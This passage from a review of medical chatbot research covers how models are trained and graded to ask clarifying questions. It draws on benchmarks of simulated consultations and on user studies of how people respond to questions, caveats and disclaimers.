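If a whole conversation gets one score, GRPO rewards the pointless questions in it along with the useful ones. Several projects try to separate them. According to *ATPO* (2026), the earlier project ProMed measures each question's contribution with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *PCQC* (2026) compares the question the model asked with others it could have asked at the same point. If the model asks for a feverish child's exact temperature, this comparison could show that asking for the child's weight would have revealed more.

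The Chinese company Baichuan penalises individual turns. In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a grader scores the whole conversation, and a second check looks for faults such as repeated questions in each exchange. The advantage of exchange $j$ is

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R$ is the score of the conversation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\gamma_j$ is 1 for a faultless exchange and about 0.1 for a repetition. Suppose a conversation scores 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its faultless exchanges have an advantage of +1, and the one with the repeated question has −5.3. The update therefore discourages the repetition without discouraging the rest of the conversation.

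Baichuan reports that Baichuan-M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench and 44.4 on HealthBench Hard. Its gains over its predecessor, Baichuan-M2, were especially large in context-seeking and context awareness, which the company attributes to training on consultations. This is the most direct sign so far that training on whole conversations can improve scores on a single-turn test of asking questions. But Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for Baichuan-M2, and the company also changed its rubrics and added fact-checking, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the consultations.

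The company also tested Baichuan-M3 on ScanBench, its own set of 303 simulated consultations. The model scored 74.9 for its questions, more than 20 points above experienced hospital physicians. Each case has a checklist of about 29 items that a doctor might cover, so a physician who asks six well-chosen questions and stops would score badly. The model also beat the physicians on the final diagnosis, so thoroughness doesn't explain its whole lead.

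### When more questions don't help

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use the answers they get from a simulated patient. Earlier tests such as MediQ (2024) also had models question a simulated patient, but MedRoundsQA lets researchers compare how a model does in conversation with how it does when given a full written record of the same case. Each of its 1,387 exam cases is rewritten as a record with up to 24 kinds of information. In one condition, a model reads the record and gives a diagnosis. In the other, it starts with a brief note and has up to 20 turns to question the patient. All 15 models did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 percentage points.

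| Model | Accuracy with the full record | Accuracy in conversation | Share of the record uncovered | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14% | 13.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.3% | 36.4% | 12% | 10.8 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10% | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30% | 18.3 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 48.0% | 19.9% | 22% | 17.6 |
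| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 24% | 11.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the most turns and uncovered more than twice as much of the record as Kimi-K2.5, but it answered correctly far less often. Baichuan-M2 lost 28 points even though its developers had built a patient simulator to train it. When Mohamed and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed, accuracy usually stopped rising after 6 to 12 turns.

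Three resident physicians used the same interface for 60 difficult cases. They averaged 48% accuracy in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12 turns. So the cases were not impossible, and shorter conversations could be enough for someone who knew what to ask.

Mohamed and colleagues also examined 943 wrong diagnoses from three of the models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the decisive question. In 40%, it hedged or fell back on general advice even after it had gathered enough evidence. A reward for asking questions could help with the missed questions, but a loose criterion for expressing uncertainty could make the hedging worse.

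These results don't show that asking is harmful. The 13 to 39 points are the gap between having all the information and having to ask for it. The rule for asking depends instead on how a conversation compares with an immediate answer to the same incomplete message, which Mohamed and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't test any of the models leading in autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

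*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) found another decline in longer conversations. The study took real questions from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients, gave five models the patients' messages one at a time, and graded each reply against the physician's. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first message to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. The other three models also got worse.

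Mistakes in the models' earlier replies might have misled them later in the conversation. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced those replies with the physicians' own. The scores didn't recover, and GPT-5's score for the third message fell further, to 50.0. They conclude that the scores fell mostly because follow-up questions are harder. The patients chose those questions, so the decline is weak evidence about whether a model's own questions would help. But it suggests that developers shouldn't estimate the value of tailored advice from how well a model answers first messages.

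### Patients who always reply

The simulated user is the weakest part of this approach. In AskBench, the user always replies, never gets tired and knows every fact on the list. A real mother is unlikely to know her son's pulse and breathing rate. In the rule for asking, $d$ is zero and $c$ is close to zero, so any question that improves the answer is worth asking. A model trained with this user could learn to ask far more questions than most people would tolerate.

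Making simulated patients more realistic is difficult. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that smaller models playing patients gave details nobody had asked for, contradicted their own medical profiles, or ended the conversation too early. Baichuan divided the simulation among three parts: one determines when the conversation is over, one writes replies that fit the patient's personality, and one checks the replies against the profile.

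The company later used patients who took more initiative, but these patients disrupted the consultations and made the training hard to reproduce, so it went back to passive patients for Baichuan-M3. Three-quarters of the training conversations start at the beginning of a consultation. The rest start partway through, with the patient interrupting to ask something, often out of worry. The interruption is scripted, and afterwards the patient goes back to passively answering questions. Using passive patients made training more stable, but it removed behaviour that health chatbots have to handle every day.

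Mohamed and colleagues use somewhat more demanding simulated patients, who say they aren't sure when the record lacks a fact and can differ in education, fluency, occupation and mood while the medical facts stay the same. Models were 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate with the least educated patients than with the most educated. The same question can therefore be less useful when the answer is vague, and a reward based on articulate patients would not account for this.

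Changing the language model that played the patient altered accuracy by at most 2 points, so the results don't depend much on the choice of simulator. But because all the simulators followed the same rules, this doesn't show that they behave like real patients.

Developers could have the simulated user quit with probability $d$ after each message. The grader would score the advice received so far and subtract $c$ for every extra turn. With the values from the first table and a 35% chance of leaving, a bare question would average 5.35 and an answer-and-ask reply 7.45, so training would favour giving advice before the user replies. The simulated user could also answer "I don't know" to some questions and become more likely to leave as the number of questions increases. These settings would determine how much the model learns to ask, so developers would need to base them on how real users respond.

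## What people do with questions and caveats

A simulated user reads and answers every question, but real people skim replies, miss the question at the end or don't see why it matters. They may miss caveats in the same way. Rubric scores don't measure any of this, so criteria for asking clarifying questions and stating uncertainty also need evidence from real users.

### Google's studies of context-seeking

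Researchers at Google ran four studies with 163 people in total and published them in October 2025 as *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In the first three, 33 people each spent an hour with a researcher, discussing a recent health question of their own and trying different assistants or layouts.

The first study involved ten people with unexplained symptoms. One version of the assistant listed possible causes immediately, with its questions underneath. The other asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer. Eight of the ten preferred the version that waited, and one of them said it was more like talking to a doctor. But nine of the ten answered questions from the version that listed causes first.

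In the second study, eleven people with a wider range of health questions compared a tuned assistant, which answered first and then asked questions, with the model it was built from. Only one person in ten directly answered the tuned assistant's questions. The others asked for more detail about something in the reply, moved on to a related topic or corrected a wrong assumption. When the researchers asked why, participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions, or hadn't thought a good answer depended on them. One described them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

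A drop from nine in ten to one in ten is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small. The researchers blame long replies with questions in inconsistent places, sometimes in the middle of the text. People tended to skim these replies, while those in the first study more often read everything. But the cause remains uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two assistants wrote the long replies, and the second study also included questions that weren't about symptoms. Shorter replies might not please everyone, because participants said they valued the long ones.

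For the third study, the team always put the questions at the end and tried two layouts with 12 people. One showed the answer and the questions in a single column. The other moved the answer to a separate column on the right, leaving only the questions in the conversation. Six people preferred two columns, four preferred the single column, and one had no preference. They all wanted the answer visible from the start instead of hidden behind a button.

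Questions can also fail because the user answers only some of them, as in one conversation printed in the paper. A man asked for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. The assistant asked three questions, including one about medicines that could affect his platelet count, and he answered only the one about his test result. The assistant kept asking several questions at a time and getting one answer, and he did not mention hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count, until his fifth message. The assistant later concluded that his count had risen to 642,000, and he had to explain that it had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. A rubric would probably have given the first reply full credit for asking about medicines, even though he did not answer that question at the time.

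### The comparison with Gemini

The fourth study was larger and compared a tuned assistant with the two-column layout to Gemini 2.5 Flash with an ordinary layout. The 130 US adults in the study asked both assistants about their own health, spending at least three minutes with each, in random order and without knowing which was which. In the conversations that participants agreed to share, the tuned assistant asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini.

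When people rated each assistant separately, they scored the tuned one higher than Gemini on helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, tailoring, understanding of their goals and efficiency. When they compared the two directly, they preferred the tuned one on all of these except efficiency, where they were neutral. They were also neutral on ease of use and on which assistant they would choose for a future question. The result for relevance means little, since Gemini asked hardly any questions that people could rate. The neutral answers about future use are more informative, because they suggest that people can find an assistant more helpful without being keener to use it again.

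The effect on the length of conversations depended on what people asked about.

| What the person asked about | Average turns with the tuned assistant | Average turns with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of symptoms | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Anything else | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Only the difference for symptoms was statistically significant, as the value of information would predict. Facts about a person affect the likely cause of their headache but not what a vaccine protects against. In the second study, too, people who preferred the untuned model said their questions needed less narrowing down. Rubric writers therefore have more reason to reward a clarifying question when someone describes symptoms than when someone wants a general fact.

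The researchers acknowledge that the assistant's behaviour and the layout changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. They did not measure whether the advice was more accurate or whether anyone's health improved. Because participants had agreed to spend three minutes with each assistant, the study gives no estimate of how many ordinary users would leave when asked a question.

### Points for a question nobody answers

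In the earlier rubric for the parent who asks about paracetamol, asking for the child's age or weight earns 7 of 35 points, whether the question stands out or comes after several paragraphs about fever. Training on such a rubric favours a full answer with a question added. People may respond to a long reply of that kind as they did in Google's second study, so the model could earn points for a question that nobody answers.

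With the values used earlier for whole conversations, an answered question adds 3 to the value of the advice. If 80% of users answer, the question adds 2.4 on average. If only 10% do, it adds 0.3, which is less than the assumed penalty of 0.5 for an extra turn. The rubric gives 7 points in both cases.

A stricter criterion could address the two reasons participants gave for not answering. For example, it might require that the reply "asks for the child's weight on a separate line and says that the dose depends on it". The separate line makes the question harder to miss, and the explanation makes it harder to mistake for a rhetorical one. This wording is untested, and it would still reward asking the question whether or not the parent answers. Changes to the app's design, such as a separate column for answers, may also help, but a rubric for text can't reward them.

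### Less checking after a question

Even when people answer, the exchange may make them less careful with the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away. Each person saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For instance, a lock had to be installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one with a two-week delivery time.

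| Measure | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The first group had less reason to ask for changes because their recommendations followed preferences they had just stated, while the other group got options picked at random. But a better fit was not a good reason to accept a recommendation that missed a deadline. People were also worse at catching faults close to what the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else.

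These decisions weren't medical, and people may check a child's dose more carefully than a lock's delivery date. But a parent could make a similar mistake. Having just given the child's weight, they may readily trust a dose "for 16 kg", even if the reply overlooks their earlier remark that the child had paracetamol an hour ago.

The experiment also shows that ratings of helpfulness and tailoring, such as Google's, can't establish that clarifying questions lead to better decisions. Much like users of Google's tuned assistant, people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they let more errors through. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the change.

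### Good models, poor results with users

The best-known evidence that a capable model may not help its users is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 UK adults act out medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

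Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show where the information got lost.

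| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second suggests that users didn't pass on everything the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Clarifying questions might have helped in the other nine, but only if the user had answered them.

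But the larger loss came after the models had suggested conditions. They mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations on average, while users included one in at most about half as many final answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34% of the suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users reported, 39% were right, so users were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. More clarifying questions wouldn't solve that problem. It would help more if the model identified the most likely suggestion and gave its confidence, provided that confidence was calibrated.

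The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey. All three models are also well behind those of autumn 2026. Newer models may ask better questions and make bad suggestions less often, but the study gives little reason to accept test scores as proof of that. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Simulated users did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly matched the humans' results.

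### Whether readers notice a caveat

A rubric can reward careful wording that readers overlook. *But it sounded confident* tested how the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of a chatbot's medical advice affect people's decisions. Tentative wording had little effect, because participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whatever its tone. Disclaimers made people slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect depended heavily on the scenario. Participants usually recognised accurate advice and often spotted inaccurate advice, but they could miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed harmless.

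Earlier research cited by Zheng and colleagues found a stronger effect. People relied less on an answer when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, for example with "I'm not sure, but". Readers can easily overlook the word "may" in a sentence about side effects, but they are more likely to notice when a chatbot says it is unsure. That could explain the difference between the findings, although the experiments may also have differed in other ways. The risk for rubric writers is that a grader credits every "may" and "might" as a statement of uncertainty while readers still take the advice as certain.

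General warnings have a different weakness in that they reduce trust less than specific ones do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a set of cards that explained the risks of language models and gave an example of each. The 500 participants then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and rated their trust in such tools from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.13 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards, a moderate difference. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining why models make mistakes had no clear additional effect.

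The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge were more confident with the cards than without, so warnings may be easier to use for people who already understand the technology. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's decisions improved.

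Lower trust is useful if people trusted the tools too much, but a general warning, like a stock disclaimer, applies equally to good and bad answers. Participants also had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which made the cards much harder to ignore than a sentence in a chat. A disclaimer at the end of a long reply will probably have less effect.

A hedge about one claim, such as "trials haven't settled this," could work better than a stock disclaimer because readers can see what to doubt. Neither of these two health experiments made that comparison, so the case for specific hedges rests mainly on the reasoning in the section on uncertainty.

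### Patients before a clinic visit

Patients will answer many questions if they know what the questions are for. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's history-taking system AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms, summarised its understanding so they could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

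Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and the analysis covers the 98 who also kept their appointment. The 14 who didn't finish dropped out because of technical failures, departures from the study protocol or exclusion rules, and no patient asked to end the chat. This is a much better response than in Google's second study, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The patients had to use a computer instead of a phone. They also had more reasons to stay than a chatbot user with a passing worry, because they had an appointment to prepare for, received at least $25 and knew that a doctor was watching the chat live.

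The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between its diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

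The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who chatted with AMIE fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment. The 90% figure may be too high, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and most of their doctors had probably seen AMIE's suggestions before diagnosing them. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, where a missed question could do the most harm.

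As the conversations went on and patients gave more answers, AMIE became more confident in its diagnoses whether or not they were right, and its confidence was not associated with accuracy.

Doctors also rated AMIE higher than patients did on understanding concerns, addressing them, showing empathy and looking after the patient's welfare. Fewer than half of the patients thought the system seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients and doctors often disagree about ordinary appointments as well. A model trained on physicians' criteria could therefore satisfy physicians and still leave patients unsure whether to answer its questions truthfully.
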